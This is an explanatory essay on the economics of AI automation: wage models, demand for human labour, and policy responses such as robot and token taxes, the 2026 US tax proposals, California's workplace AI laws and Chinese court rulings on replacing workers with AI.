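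The argument needs fewer assumptions than that of Barnett and colleagues. It must be possible to build a machine that does the job, and customers must accept it, which they may not if they are paying for human company. Wages must also rise faster than the price of robots. If robots require scarce metals that become more expensive as the economy grows, the wage above which a robot is cheaper than a worker could rise almost as fast as wages do.

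### Could a law hold where profit does not?

The wage argument addresses when replacing workers becomes profitable, but a law can forbid profitable practices. According to research cited by Frey and colleagues, children made up about half of Britain's textile workers in the 1830s because they could operate the simple early machines. In 1833, Parliament banned most textile mills from employing children under nine, and later laws went further. Mill owners had to give up cheap labour, but Britain remained a leading textile exporter for decades. Economic historians disagree about how much of the decline in child labour came from these laws and how much from better machines and rising family incomes.

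The cost of a law that reserves jobs for people depends heavily on how many jobs it covers. If the price of a robot that could replace the worker earning $40,000 a year fell to $100,000, the robot would cost $10,000 a year at a 10% return, ignoring repairs and electricity. Reserving her job for a person would then cost $30,000 a year, and this could never exceed her wage, however cheap robots became. A rich country could afford that for its nurses, and foreign hospitals couldn't undercut them because bedside care has to be given locally. If the law covered every job, the country would also give up the growth that comes from machines building more machines, and that loss would get larger every year.

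Limits on automation are also harder to enforce when violations are hard to see. AI Impacts points out that anybody can see when a company starts building a nuclear power station, while a data centre that trains a new AI model may look like one that updates a search engine. Similarly, inspectors could find a robot on a hospital ward quite easily, but they would have more trouble proving that software had written most of a law firm's letters before a lawyer signed them.

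A permanent ban would also have to survive every future government. If there were a 2% chance each year that parliament repealed it, the ban would have a 36% chance of lasting 50 years and a 13% chance of lasting 100. Almost any law with a constant risk of repeal will eventually fall, so Barnett and colleagues are probably right in the sense that full automation would come in the long run. But at a 2% annual risk, the ban would last 50 years on average, which is longer than most careers. Grace thinks people often mistakenly treat a temporary delay as no delay at all.

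The risk of repeal depends partly on whether people think resistance is worth the trouble. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes two historians who warn that believing that technology drives history has real consequences even if the belief is false. The risk also depends on how many voters benefit from the ban. While it is in force, most adults still work and have a reason to defend it, as guild members defended the rules that protected their trades. If a government repealed the ban and machines took over their jobs, the workers who had wanted it could no longer strike to get it back.

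## If machines could do every job, would people still be paid for any?

Even without a ban, people might keep some paid work after machines can do all of it. As long as machines are limited in number, their owners will use them where they earn the most and may leave other tasks to people. Some customers would also pay extra for a person. Neither guarantees a wage people can live on.

### Comparative advantage

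Suppose a robot can translate ten letters or give four haircuts in an hour, while Maria can translate one letter or give two haircuts. The robot is faster at both. But if Maria cuts hair for an hour, she saves the robot half an hour, in which it can translate five letters. She could have translated only one herself, so she cuts hair and the robot translates.

Economists say Maria has a comparative advantage in cutting hair. David Ricardo used the idea in 1817 to explain why a country can gain from trade even if it is worse than its partner at making everything.

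Maria's pay depends on what the robot costs. If the robot rents for $40 an hour, a robot haircut costs $10, so Maria can charge up to $10 a haircut and earn $20 an hour. If robots become so plentiful that the rent falls to $2, a robot haircut costs 50 cents. Maria then keeps her comparative advantage and her job, but she earns $1 an hour.

That dollar still buys two haircuts or five translated letters, as $20 did before. If robots lowered all other prices by the same proportion, Maria would be no poorer. But if her food and housing still cost $30 a day because land is scarce, she can no longer pay for them with eight hours of work.

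Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* also argues against relying on comparative advantage to keep wages up. When only people can work, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and the resulting labor shortage pushes wages back up. With machines, wages could stay below subsistence, because machines could replace the missing workers and might need less energy than a person to do the same work.

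### Would wages rise or fall?

Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of robots to immigration. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as natives, wages return to their old level once there is enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, natives as a group earn more, though those who compete most directly with the newcomers may earn less.

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Trammell gives a formula for machines that can produce everything alone but still benefit slightly from human help. In simplified form it is

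Y = (√M + √L)²,

where Y is output, L is the number of workers and M is the number of machines, each of which can produce as much alone as a worker can. The wage is 1 + √(M/L), so it rises as machines multiply. If machines are perfect substitutes, the wage stays at 1. If land is also scarce, each additional machine leaves less of it for everyone else, and the wage falls.

The table shows the wage as a multiple of what it would be without machines, assuming that technology stays the same.

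| Machines per worker | Close but imperfect substitutes | Perfect substitutes | Perfect substitutes, land earns 5% of income | Perfect substitutes, land earns 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 101 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.01 |

In the first case, workers become a hundred times richer even though their share of income falls to 1%. A small difference between people and machines can therefore greatly affect wages.

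Scarcity of land would have little effect on wages if land's share of income stayed around 5%, since it would take 10²⁰ machines per worker to cut wages by 90%. Land's share would probably have to rise a lot before wages in rich countries fell below subsistence, and it would rise if machines were a poor substitute for land. In poor countries, where many people already earn little more than they need to survive, a much smaller fall in wages would be enough. Better technology could offset the scarcity of land. In Trammell and Korinek's model with land, wages settle at a constant level if technology improves the productivity of machines and workers equally.

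The Epoch AI article is more pessimistic. It gives a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence by 2045, and a two in three chance by 2125, though these are guesses and not derived from a model. In the short run, the number of AI workers could grow faster than the roads, railways and factories they use. If AI multiplied the effective workforce by eight while everything else stayed the same, the standard formula in which capital earns a third of income implies that wages would halve. In the long run, technological progress must slow down, because even 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹. That is a good argument against permanent growth, but weak evidence about the next hundred years.

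Wages could also fall because investors stop buying equipment for workers. A van makes a delivery driver more productive, but the same money could buy a robot that needs no driver. As robots improve, a van has to earn more to be worth buying, so companies buy fewer vans and each driver delivers less. In Trammell and Korinek's version of this case, the wage is proportional to

B × A^(−α/(1 − α)),

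where A is the productivity of robots, B is the level of the technology that helps workers, and α is capital's share of income in the part of the economy that employs people. If α is one third, making robots four times as productive halves wages. Wages rise only if the technology that helps workers improves more than half as fast as the robots do.

There is no reliable estimate of where wages would end up. Korinek and Suh calculated in 2024 that wages would rise and then fall to a low level. Trammell objects that the low level comes from an arbitrary choice about which features of today's economy to hold constant while machines become perfect substitutes for workers. An equally reasonable choice would give a very different wage. The initial rise is better supported, because partial automation concentrates people on the tasks that machines can't yet do.

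### When computing power can do any work

In Restrepo's model, people's wages come to depend on the computing power their work saves. If replacing a nurse for an hour would use computing power that could otherwise produce $30 worth of goods, she can earn up to $30. As computing power grows, output grows with it, but her wage stays the same.

Labour's share of income therefore falls towards zero. By Restrepo's figures, the brains of eight billion people perform between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ computations per second, while all the world's computers perform about 10²¹. He cites an estimate that computers could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. People might still work in crafts or hospitality, but their wages couldn't keep rising, because companies would automate the work once computing power became cheaper than paying them.

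Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages would be higher than in an economy without AI. Suppose a representative 1% of workers moved to a region without AI and worked as people had before. They would produce as much as they used to. If they had been earning less than that in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output, and in a competitive market somebody would already have done it. Total wages therefore can't fall below their old level, although individual workers' wages can.

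This result holds only if markets are competitive, returns to scale are constant, and computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the workers in the AI-free region also needed farmland, AI companies might outbid them for it. The workers might also need vans and tools that investors no longer wanted to supply. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, which would limit the loss.

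Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, call the gain to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with no automation at all, so his result doesn't show whether workers would be better off than they are today. The owners of AI systems might also become powerful enough to pay workers less than they contribute.

The transition could be hard on some workers even if wages ended up high. In Restrepo's model, wages adjust gradually if automation is limited mainly by computing power. If it is limited by what AI can do, people with skills AI still lacks may earn a large premium, then lose it suddenly when AI learns the last of their tasks. But such losses could take a long time to arrive. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision can already do. It estimated that employing people for these tasks would remain cost-effective for decades,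 even if the cost of automation halved every year.

### Work that people want a person to do

The cost of a machine limits a person's wage only if customers accept the machine instead. Robots cannot give a concert by human musicians, however well they play. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, an essay by Trammell, calls such goods "human-intrinsic" and argues that they are a reason to doubt that all labour could ever be automated.

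Korinek's list of work that might survive includes childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and human oversight of AI. Sport is probably the clearest case. People still follow human chess champions, even though computers have played better than any person for decades. Oversight is different because its value comes from having people decide what AI should aim for. It could be very important without employing many people.

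Care is harder to classify. Restrepo asks whether parents would refuse better treatment for a sick child because it came from an AI that lacked the human touch. Most presumably would not, but they might still want a person to sit with the child, so a hospital could automate the treatment and still employ some nurses.

### How much more do buyers pay?

In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, reports an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and that of an AI-generated one by 21%. But in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas said that whether there was one copy or 500 made no difference to the value of AI prints. Both accounts suggest that people see AI art as easier to reproduce. The percentages measure the value of exclusivity, not how much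 more people paid for human work. Imas told Patel that bidders valued the human-made print much more highly, but he didn't give a figure.

What people say about AI can differ from what they pay. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 participants the beginning of a short story and told them that either a person or an AI had written it. Participants who thought it was by AI rated it lower, but they were willing to give as much money and effort to read the rest as those who thought a person wrote it. Afterwards, almost 40% of participants said they would have paid less for an AI story than a human one, according to Abel and Johnson's summary of the study.

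Labels also affect how people judge pictures. In research described by Columbia Business School, people generally couldn't tell AI images from lesser-known works by artists such as Gauguin and Warhol, even when they felt sure they could. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found that people rated the creative value of a picture labelled as human-made higher when they compared it with pictures labelled as AI-made. Human artists might benefit from the contrast, as long as buyers can trust the label.

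Evidence from an actual market is less encouraging for artists. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studied an online marketplace for creative goods. Goldberg told Stanford Graduate School of Business that their results suggest AI products are substitutes for human ones, and he thought AI squeezing people out might be a real concern. He and Lam still oppose a ban, because buyers benefit from AI.

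We can't tell from these results what happens when the machine version is a hundred times cheaper. Suppose a painter charges $300 for a portrait, a machine version costs $200, and $300 is the most a customer would pay for the painter's. If the machine version's price falls to $2, the customer might still pay 50% more for the painter's work ($3) or $100 more ($102). In both cases the painter loses most of her income, unless customers come to value human work more as they get richer.

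Imas expects that people would still be paid for some jobs. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. As food became cheaper, people spent more of their money on other things, especially services. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the gap was larger for restaurants, entertainment and education. Starbucks reversed some of its automation and hired more baristas after deciding that personal service brought customers in. But its coffee still costs several dollars, so we can't tell from this how many customers would stay if a machine next door sold the same drink for 20 cents.

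Trammell replied to Imas that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages, yet they still spend a negligible share of their income on human performers. In the interview with Patel, he imagined a Mongolian economist in 1400 who might have expected people, as they grew richer, to get enough yogurt, yurts and horses and spend the rest on singers. Instead, inventors created many new things to buy, and Trammell expects this to continue. Imas agrees that it could, and says economists lack the data to settle the question. He proposes asking customers how much they would pay for the same service with a person doing all, some or none of the tasks.

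### Are people like horses?

Around 1920, American farms had about 25 million horses and mules. By 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over most of their work, about 3 million were left. Pessimists fear that AI could do the same to human workers.

But people still pay for horse riding, racing and breeding, for which a motorbike is no substitute. Trammell and Korinek point out that total spending on horses, adjusted for prices, has risen and fallen with technology and taste since cars replaced horses for most purposes. This suggests that demand for human work could survive too, but much of the money spent on horses goes to stables, vets and landowners, and it supports far fewer horses than before.

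Imas sees an important difference between people and horses: a patient may care who delivers a diagnosis, but a farmer didn't care whether a horse or a tractor ploughed the field. *AGI will not make labor worthless* adds that people can find new ways to work with machines, and that they control the wealth that automation creates and can spend it on one another's services. Horses had no such wealth. But it helps only the people who own some of it, and they might prefer to buy what machines make.

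### How many jobs, and at what pay?

Imas counts nearly 50 million Americans, roughly a third of all workers, in education, care, hospitality and similar services. This count covers present employment and doesn't forecast how many of these jobs would remain. Many exist because no machine can yet do them, and customers might not miss the person who takes a hotel booking. Trammell's negligible share for performers is too low as a guide to all human-intrinsic work because it leaves out people such as therapists and nursery teachers.

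Pay would depend on how much customers spent on human work and how many people competed to do it. Suppose total income rises tenfold, from 100, of which workers now receive 60, to 1,000. Suppose also that people can find jobs only where customers want a person to do the work. If customers spend 10% of their income on such work and half of today's workers do it, average pay is more than three times today's. If customers spend 1%, average pay is a third of today's. No existing evidence shows which outcome is more realistic.

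The kind of work also matters. One singer can entertain millions of people through recordings, so a few performers could take most of the money spent on music. A childminder can look after only a few children, so the same spending on childcare would employ many more people. But if millions of displaced workers wanted to become childminders, their competition would hold pay down. Similarly, American telephone operators whose jobs companies automated between 1920 and 1940 found other work but generally earned less, according to the interview with Patel.

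Low wages would not necessarily make people poor. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse, perhaps below subsistence, while living standards rise because people also have other income, such as returns on investments. Someone with a large pension fund could do well, but someone who had no savings, and could not offer work that customers wanted a person to do, would depend on what governments collected from the owners of the machines.

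## Can taxes slow automation?

Governments currently collect far more tax from work than from machines. An American employer who hires a clerk pays payroll tax on her wages, and she also pays payroll tax and income tax herself. Neither tax applies to software that does her job. A company can immediately deduct both her wages and the price of the software from its taxable profit, though critics of this system often point to the software deduction. That immediate deduction matters because it removes most of the tax that used to fall on machines.

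In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated the effective tax rate on labour at 25.5% to 33.5%. They put the rate on software and equipment at about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. About half of this decline came from rules that let companies deduct the cost of machines sooner.

According to Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation*, a summary of the paper, the three economists wanted Congress to cut back those rules. In 2025 Congress did the opposite and made immediate deduction permanent. The Congressional Research Service calculates in *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) that this lowered the rate for corporations from 10.8% to 3.3% on equipment, from 20.2% to 1.8% on packaged software, and from 13.3% to 1.8% on custom software. If a company borrows the full price of the software, the rate is −23.3%,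 so taxpayers subsidise the purchase. These figures use a different method from the earlier 5%, so the two don't form a single series.

Tax rates alone exaggerate how much the taxation of machines matters. A tax on labour applies to the whole wage, but a tax on software applies only to the investor's return after depreciation. Suppose a program costs $100,000, loses a third of its value each year and has to return 5% after tax. Without tax, it must earn about $38,300 a year. A 30% tax on the return raises that to about $40,500, or 6% more. With a 30% tax on labour, the employer pays $100 for every $70 the worker keeps. Equal rates would therefore still tax labour more heavily than software, and cutting taxes on work would narrow the gap more than raising taxes on software. The Congressional Research Service likewise expects the 2025 tax changes to raise business investment by only about 1.4%.

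Some economists dispute the diagnosis. ITIF (2020), a technology think tank, argued that a related MIT report had misjudged the relative taxes on labour and machinery, and that taxing machinery more would slow wage growth. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that the argument leaves out what cashiers can produce elsewhere once self-checkout machines replace them. How much they produce depends on how quickly they find other work, as with the translator's free day.

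### The case for and against taxing machines

In 1971, the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees gave a general reason not to tax what firms use in production. Suppose a bakery can knead its dough by machine for 30 dollars a day or by hand for 40. A tax of 15 dollars a day on the machine leads the baker to switch to hand kneading, and the same bread now takes 10 dollars a day more in labour and materials to make. The government could have taxed bread or incomes instead and had those 10 dollars to distribute.

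This reasoning assumes that the government can set its other taxes as it likes. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that with the right taxes on labour and capital, a tax on automation would be unnecessary. They estimate the right rates at 18.2% on labour and 26.7% on capital, whereas the United States taxes labour more heavily than capital. Adopting these rates would raise employment by 4%, but the welfare gain would equal only 0.38% of consumption.

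If Congress won't change those rates, the second-best policy in Acemoglu and colleagues' model is an automation tax of about 10%. Firms would then replace a worker only where doing so cut the cost of the task by more than 10%. A shop that pays a cashier $20 would keep her if a machine cost $19 for the same work, but would replace her if it cost $2. The tax would raise employment by 1.1%. Unlike a tax on all machines, it would not fall on tools that make workers more productive, such as a builder's drill. The best combination in the model is an automation tax of 12.9% and a slightly lower tax on capital.

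Other economists justify a robot tax as a way to reduce inequality. A clerk and a plumber with the same pay owe the same income tax, even if robots threaten only the clerk. A robot tax can support the clerk's wage when the income tax can't. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning estimate that the tax should be between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. Uwe Thuemmel also finds that a positive tax is best for the United States, but the benefit is small and nearly vanishes as robots get cheaper. In a model by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, the best tax falls to zero once today's routine workers have retired, because younger people choose their occupations knowing what robots can do.

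These models mostly describe industrial robots, which leave workers plenty of other occupations to choose from. Human-level AI might not, and then a new generation could not avoid automation by training for different work. The three studies therefore support a low or temporary tax on automating some jobs, but they are of little use for judging such a tax in a world where machines can do every job.

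### Comparing policies in the layoff trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reach a much higher rate because their tax has a different purpose. In their model, each displaced worker costs the firms ℓ in lost sales, and the firm that displaced her bears only its own share, ℓ/N. They propose a Pigouvian tax, one that charges a decision-maker for the harm done to others. For each automated task, it is

τ = ℓ(1 − 1/N).

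With ten firms and ℓ at 0.35 of a wage, the tax is 0.315 of each wage a firm no longer pays. Subtracting the tax and the firm's own lost sales (0.035) from its saving (0.7) leaves 0.35. Each firm therefore automates 35% of its tasks, the share that maximizes the firms' combined profit.

The table applies the paper's formulas to the same ten firms under other policies.

| Policy | Tasks automated | Best level for the firms jointly |
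|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 35% |
| Tax on profits, at any rate below 100% | 66.5% | 35% |
| Basic income | 66.5% | 35% |
| Workers receive all profits | 63.6% | 35% |
| Five of the ten firms agree to act together | 59.5% on average | 35% |
| Retraining, so that displaced workers recover 80% of their pay instead of 30% | 69% | 60% |
| Automation tax of 31.5% of the wage | 35% | 35% |

A profit tax does not slow automation as long as firms can deduct the full cost of their AI, because the level of automation that earns a firm the most before a 50% tax also earns it the most after. A basic income does not slow automation either, because each layoff still reduces spending by the same amount.

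Giving workers shares helps slightly, since they spend some of the dividends on the firms' products. But no firm would do it voluntarily, because for every dollar it gave away, workers would spend 50 cents on these products, and only 5 cents of that would come back to the firm. An agreement among firms to limit automation fails because each firm does better by automating, whatever the others do. Rivals also can't easily see how much of its work a firm has automated, and once it has rebuilt its operations around AI, punishing it doesn't bring the jobs back.

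Unlike the others, retraining makes automation less harmful without slowing it. It shrinks the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them from 31.5 points to 9, but firms automate slightly more because displaced workers keep buying.

A tax that misses the ideal rate would still help. The loss to owners grows with the square of the gap between the actual and ideal rates, so a tax at half the ideal rate would remove three quarters of the loss. However, if AI also produced more per task than a person, the Red Queen effect would require a higher tax.

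The tax's effects depend on who gets the revenue. If the government kept it, each firm would end up worse off than before any firm automated, by about 5% of its original wage bill. If the firms got it all back, they would reach their maximum combined profit, but displaced workers would get nothing. If displaced workers got it all, they would keep spending, and the formula's tax rate would settle at about 22% of the wage. Firms would then automate 46% of tasks. Workers as a group would have 78% of their original income, compared with 53% without the tax, and the owners' gain from automation would fall from 1.2% of the wage bill to 0.6%.

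In the model, requiring employers to pay displaced workers severance equal to the tax would have exactly the same effect. The tax's advantage is therefore mostly practical, since a government can choose where to send the money.

### The proposals of 2026

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), by the director of AI policy at a Vanderbilt University research centre, lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and employers that automate. The last two are the most relevant here. A robot tax charges the employer who replaces a worker, while a token tax usually charges the company that supplies the AI. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and write, and AI companies often charge by the token.

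Bill Gates called for taxes on both in an August essay, which Pringle (2026) quotes at length in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*. He thought a tax would slow the move away from human labour "a little", and wanted to spare uses such as cheaper medicine and education. In 2017 he had suggested taxing a robot at about the same level as the worker it replaces, but the passages Pringle quotes contain no rate.

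Representative Greg Casar of Texas has gone furthest towards a law, with a bill that would tax large AI companies to pay for public jobs (Office of Rep. Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the starting rates, and the official record of the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) shows the bill's status.

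Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona published an economic plan in October. KJZZ's *Arizona's Sen. Gallego unveils economic plan aimed at wage stagnation* (2026) says its data-centre tax would fund community investment. iXBT's *Сенатор от Аризоны пообещал налог на роботов, дата-центры и ИИ* says the money would pay for a federal jobs programme, and that Gallego would only consider a token tax. The Office of Sen. Gallego's *Middle Class Jobs Plan Memo* (2026) set out an earlier framework in June.

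| | Base | Rate | Trigger | Use of revenue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | AI tokens and robots | None given | None given | Retraining and a stronger safety net | Essay, August 2026 |
| Casar | Value of tokens or revenue from AI, whichever yields more tax | 2% of token value or 3% of revenue at first | Rates rise when unemployment passes 5% | Public jobs in building, infrastructure and care | Introduced 6 August 2026 and sent to two House committees |
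| Gallego | Data-centre revenue; companies that automate | 10% on data centres; none given for the robot tax | None reported | Community investment or public jobs (reports differ) | Policy plan, October 2026 |
| Sanders | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 50%, once | None reported | Shares in the companies for Americans | Proposed bill |

Of Casar's two bases, 3% of revenue yields more tax than 2% of token value when an AI company sells all its tokens at market price. The token calculation matters when a company gives its model away or uses it for its own work, because the company then has little revenue to tax. For open-weight models, the company that runs the model pays the tax if it uses the model to cut workforce costs.

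PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by a legislation-tracking service, adds that the trigger is a measure of unemployment that includes people who have given up looking for work. An ordinary recession would therefore raise the tax even if AI had nothing to do with it, but the tax would not rise if workers lost good jobs and took worse ones.

Among other Democrats, Senator Mark Kelly wants to tax technology companies to help workers through job losses, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026), and Senator Elizabeth Warren would charge data centres for the energy they use. Not all of these proposals are meant to become law soon. NOTUS wrote that Gallego's earlier labour proposals had no chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, and linked such plans to likely presidential campaigns.

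AI companies have mostly proposed ways to share the gains from AI. A bill from Sen. Sanders's office cites OpenAI's idea of a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and a similar proposal from Anthropic. In 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested that about 3% of the revenue from each use of a model could go to the government. Jacobs reports in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb* that Sam Altman has also backed taxes linked to automated labour. The founder of the search company DuckDuckGo said his firm would be willing to pay a 10% token tax.

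### Would such taxes slow automation?

A 3% tax on AI revenue would hardly affect decisions to automate. If an AI translation costs 5 dollars and the translator charges 100, the tax raises the AI's price to at most 5.15. The tax would have to be 1,900% to make the two prices equal. A 3% tax would have a small effect on tasks where people and machines cost nearly the same, but falling costs would quickly undo it. If the price of AI work keeps falling by 90% a year, the delay formula gives a postponement of about five days.

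A fixed charge per token would become a larger share of the price as prices fell. If prices fell tenfold each year, a charge that began at 3% of the price would be 30% after one year and 300% after two. But it would weigh most heavily on cheap uses, including the tutoring and medical advice that Gates wants to protect. Developers could also avoid part of the charge by building models that do the same work with fewer tokens.

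Neither version distinguishes automation from augmentation. A nurse who uses AI to check a dose pays the same tax on her tokens as a hospital that uses AI to run the ward without her. By Acemoglu and colleagues' reasoning, a token tax is therefore closer to a tax on all machines than to a tax on automation. Casar's rule for open-weight models is meant to separate automation from augmentation, but a company could say that it bought AI to improve its service and that it cut staff for some other reason.

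A robot tax directly targets the replacement of workers, which makes it harder to apply because someone has to decide whether a self-checkout till, a spreadsheet or a dishwasher is a robot. Taxing firms for each worker they displace avoids that problem, but a start-up that has used AI from its first day would pay nothing because it has displaced nobody. It could then undercut an older firm that paid the tax on every job it automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think that payroll records, purchase records and audits could be used to measure displacement approximately. These methods would work better for a bank with 50,000 employees than for the start-up.

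Their tax also can't prevent full automation and isn't meant to. A firm that replaces a worker with AI saves 70% of the wage and owes 31.5% of it in tax, so the replacement is still profitable wherever integration is easy. The tax deters firms only from automating tasks that are expensive to hand over to AI, and there are fewer of those as integration gets easier.

Work can also move to places without the tax. Hospital care has to stay local, but a translation agency can buy finished translations from a country that doesn't tax AI, and the tax authority can't tell how many tokens were used to produce them. A tax on data-centre revenue is even easier to avoid, because AI companies can serve American customers from Canada. That tax would also fall on film streaming and online banking, which use the same data centres. Taxing AI companies on their sales to American customers, wherever the servers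 are, would prevent some of this avoidance, but it wouldn't stop agencies from buying finished translations abroad.

The former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers raised a broader objection in 2017, writing that Gates's proposal risked being "protectionism against progress". A robot tax protects cashiers the way a tariff on cheap foreign shoes protects shoemakers, by making everybody else pay more. Robert Seamans of New York University added that robots sometimes complement workers, so a tax could reduce hiring and wages. Pringle quotes both, along with Gates's reply that work has value beyond what it produces and that a richer society can tolerate a little inefficiency.

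The strength of Summers's objection depends on how much the machine saves. If it costs 19 dollars an hour, keeping the cashier at 20 wastes one dollar an hour, and her job may well be worth that to her and her town. But if the machine costs 2 dollars an hour, the waste rises to 18. If she could earn 10 dollars an hour elsewhere, the shop could automate, pay her the 10-dollar difference through a tax, and still save 8 dollars an hour. A robot tax is therefore easiest to defend where automation saves little, and human-level AI would presumably save a great deal.

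### South Korea's smaller tax credit

South Korea, the country people most often name as having a robot tax, reduced a subsidy rather than introducing a new tax. It gave companies a tax credit of 3% to 7%, depending on their size, for investing in equipment that raised productivity, including automation. In 2017 its government announced that it would cut the credit by up to two percentage points, and newspapers called this the world's first robot tax.

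A cut of this size should have had little effect. If it made robots 2% more expensive while their cost was falling by 10% a year, the delay formula implies that companies bought them about two months later. South Korean factories kept adding robots and still have more per worker than factories in any other country. That doesn't prove the cut had no effect, because they might have added more without it. A two-month delay would be very hard to find in yearly robot sales, which also rise and fall with orders for cars and electronics.

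### Slowing automation and sharing its proceeds

The more a tax slows automation, the less money it can raise from it. A tax that led every shop to keep its cashiers would collect nothing, because only shops that automate pay it. Most of the 2026 proposals have rates so low that they would raise money without doing much to slow automation, although their sponsors promise some of both.

Even so, the tax would not raise much yet. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about 108 billion dollars a year, and 3% of that is 3.2 billion. If a public job costs 65,000 dollars a year with benefits, that would pay for about 50,000 jobs, while one percentage point of American unemployment is about 1.7 million people. The tax would also cover other companies, and its rate would rise with unemployment, but AI revenue would have to grow many times over before the programme could replace the jobs lost in a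 severe wave of layoffs. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, sees this as a kind of insurance, since the tax will raise little if AI doesn't replace millions of workers but will provide the money if it does.

Taking a share of the companies would bring in more. Half of OpenAI and Anthropic would be worth about 1.4 trillion dollars at their November values. A fund that paid out 4% of that each year could give each American about 160 dollars a year, which is far too little to live on but would grow if the companies did. Customers would pay the same prices for AI, so their reasons to automate would not change. Investors might put less money into new AI companies if they expected a second "one-time" tax, which could unintentionally slow development somewhat.

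A public fund could also weaken resistance to automation. Citizens who received much of their income from AI companies would lose money whenever the government restricted the use of AI. People who wanted to keep particular jobs for human workers might then have to persuade voters to accept smaller payments.

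## Can labour law, collective agreements and research policy keep people in work?

A government can also protect a job by requiring a person to do it. Since 1949, New Jersey has barred drivers from filling their own petrol tanks, so every petrol station has to employ attendants. An employer can pay a tax on automation and still replace workers, but this rule forbids replacing them. Few of the new rules about AI do the same, although headlines sometimes suggest that they do.

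### What the new rules forbid

Three of the rules in the table come from a set of laws that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed in 2026. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* explains the rule on dismissals, and *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, also in National Law Review, explains the one on layoff notices. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* explains the rule on hospitals. The fourth rule comes from a Chinese court decision, which is described in Xinhua's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case*.

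| Rule | What it forbids or requires | What an employer may still do |
|---|---|---|
| California, dismissals (from July 2027) | No firing or discipline based solely on an automated system; if the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result | Decide to replace a whole department with software |
| California, layoff notices (from January 2027) | If automation causes a mass layoff, the notice must say so and name the jobs, functions and type of technology | Carry out the layoff |
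| California, hospitals and clinics | AI may not replace a licensed professional's judgment | Have one professional approve work that several used to do |
| Hangzhou, China (published April 2026) | Replacement by AI does not by itself justify ending a contract | Negotiate, retrain, offer a reasonable alternative post, or pay compensation |

The dismissal law covers how an employer reaches a decision about a particular worker. If software rates a warehouse packer as too slow, a manager has to check the rating against other evidence, such as her personnel file, before firing her. But if the manager buys packing robots and dismisses all the packers, the law does not stop it, because a person made the decision.

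The layoff notices won't save jobs either, but they should be better evidence of why companies are cutting staff than chief executives' explanations. Employers will also have to report some cases where they stop hiring because of technology, according to National Law Review's *California Signs Landmark New AI Workplace Laws on Termination, Layoffs and Surveillance*.

The hospital law comes closer to reserving work for people. So does another new California law, mentioned in ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*, which stops lawyers from handing core work wholly to AI. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) notes that judges, lawmakers and company officers already have to be natural persons. But he expects many doctors and lawyers to become a "human veneer", passing on the AI's conclusions because any changes they made would often make those conclusions worse.

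Rules that set minimum staffing levels protect more jobs than rules that require a human to approve the work. If a radiologist who reads 50 scans a day could approve 200 AI readings instead, a doctor would still sign off on every scan, but the hospital would need only a quarter as many radiologists unless it did more scans. California has required hospitals since the mid-2000s to have at least one nurse for every five patients on general medical and surgical wards, and hospitals cannot use AI to go below that ratio unless the state changes the rule.

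### The Chinese rulings

Thubron writes in *A Chinese court just ruled companies can't fire workers* that companies in China cannot lay people off or cut their pay just because AI can replace them. The case concerned a man the court calls Zhou, who checked the output of AI models for 25,000 yuan a month until AI took over the checking. His employer offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan and, when he refused, dismissed him with an offer of 311,695 yuan. Zhou asked for more, and an arbitration panel and two courts found the dismissal unlawful.

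Chinese law allows an employer to end a contract if a "major change in the objective circumstances" makes it impossible to perform. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court held that this phrase typically refers to events such as a merger or relocation, and that offering the employee a 40% pay cut was not reasonable. KIOS's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) reports that in an earlier dispute in Beijing, an arbitration panel found that a mapping company had chosen to adopt AI and could not make its employee bear the consequences.

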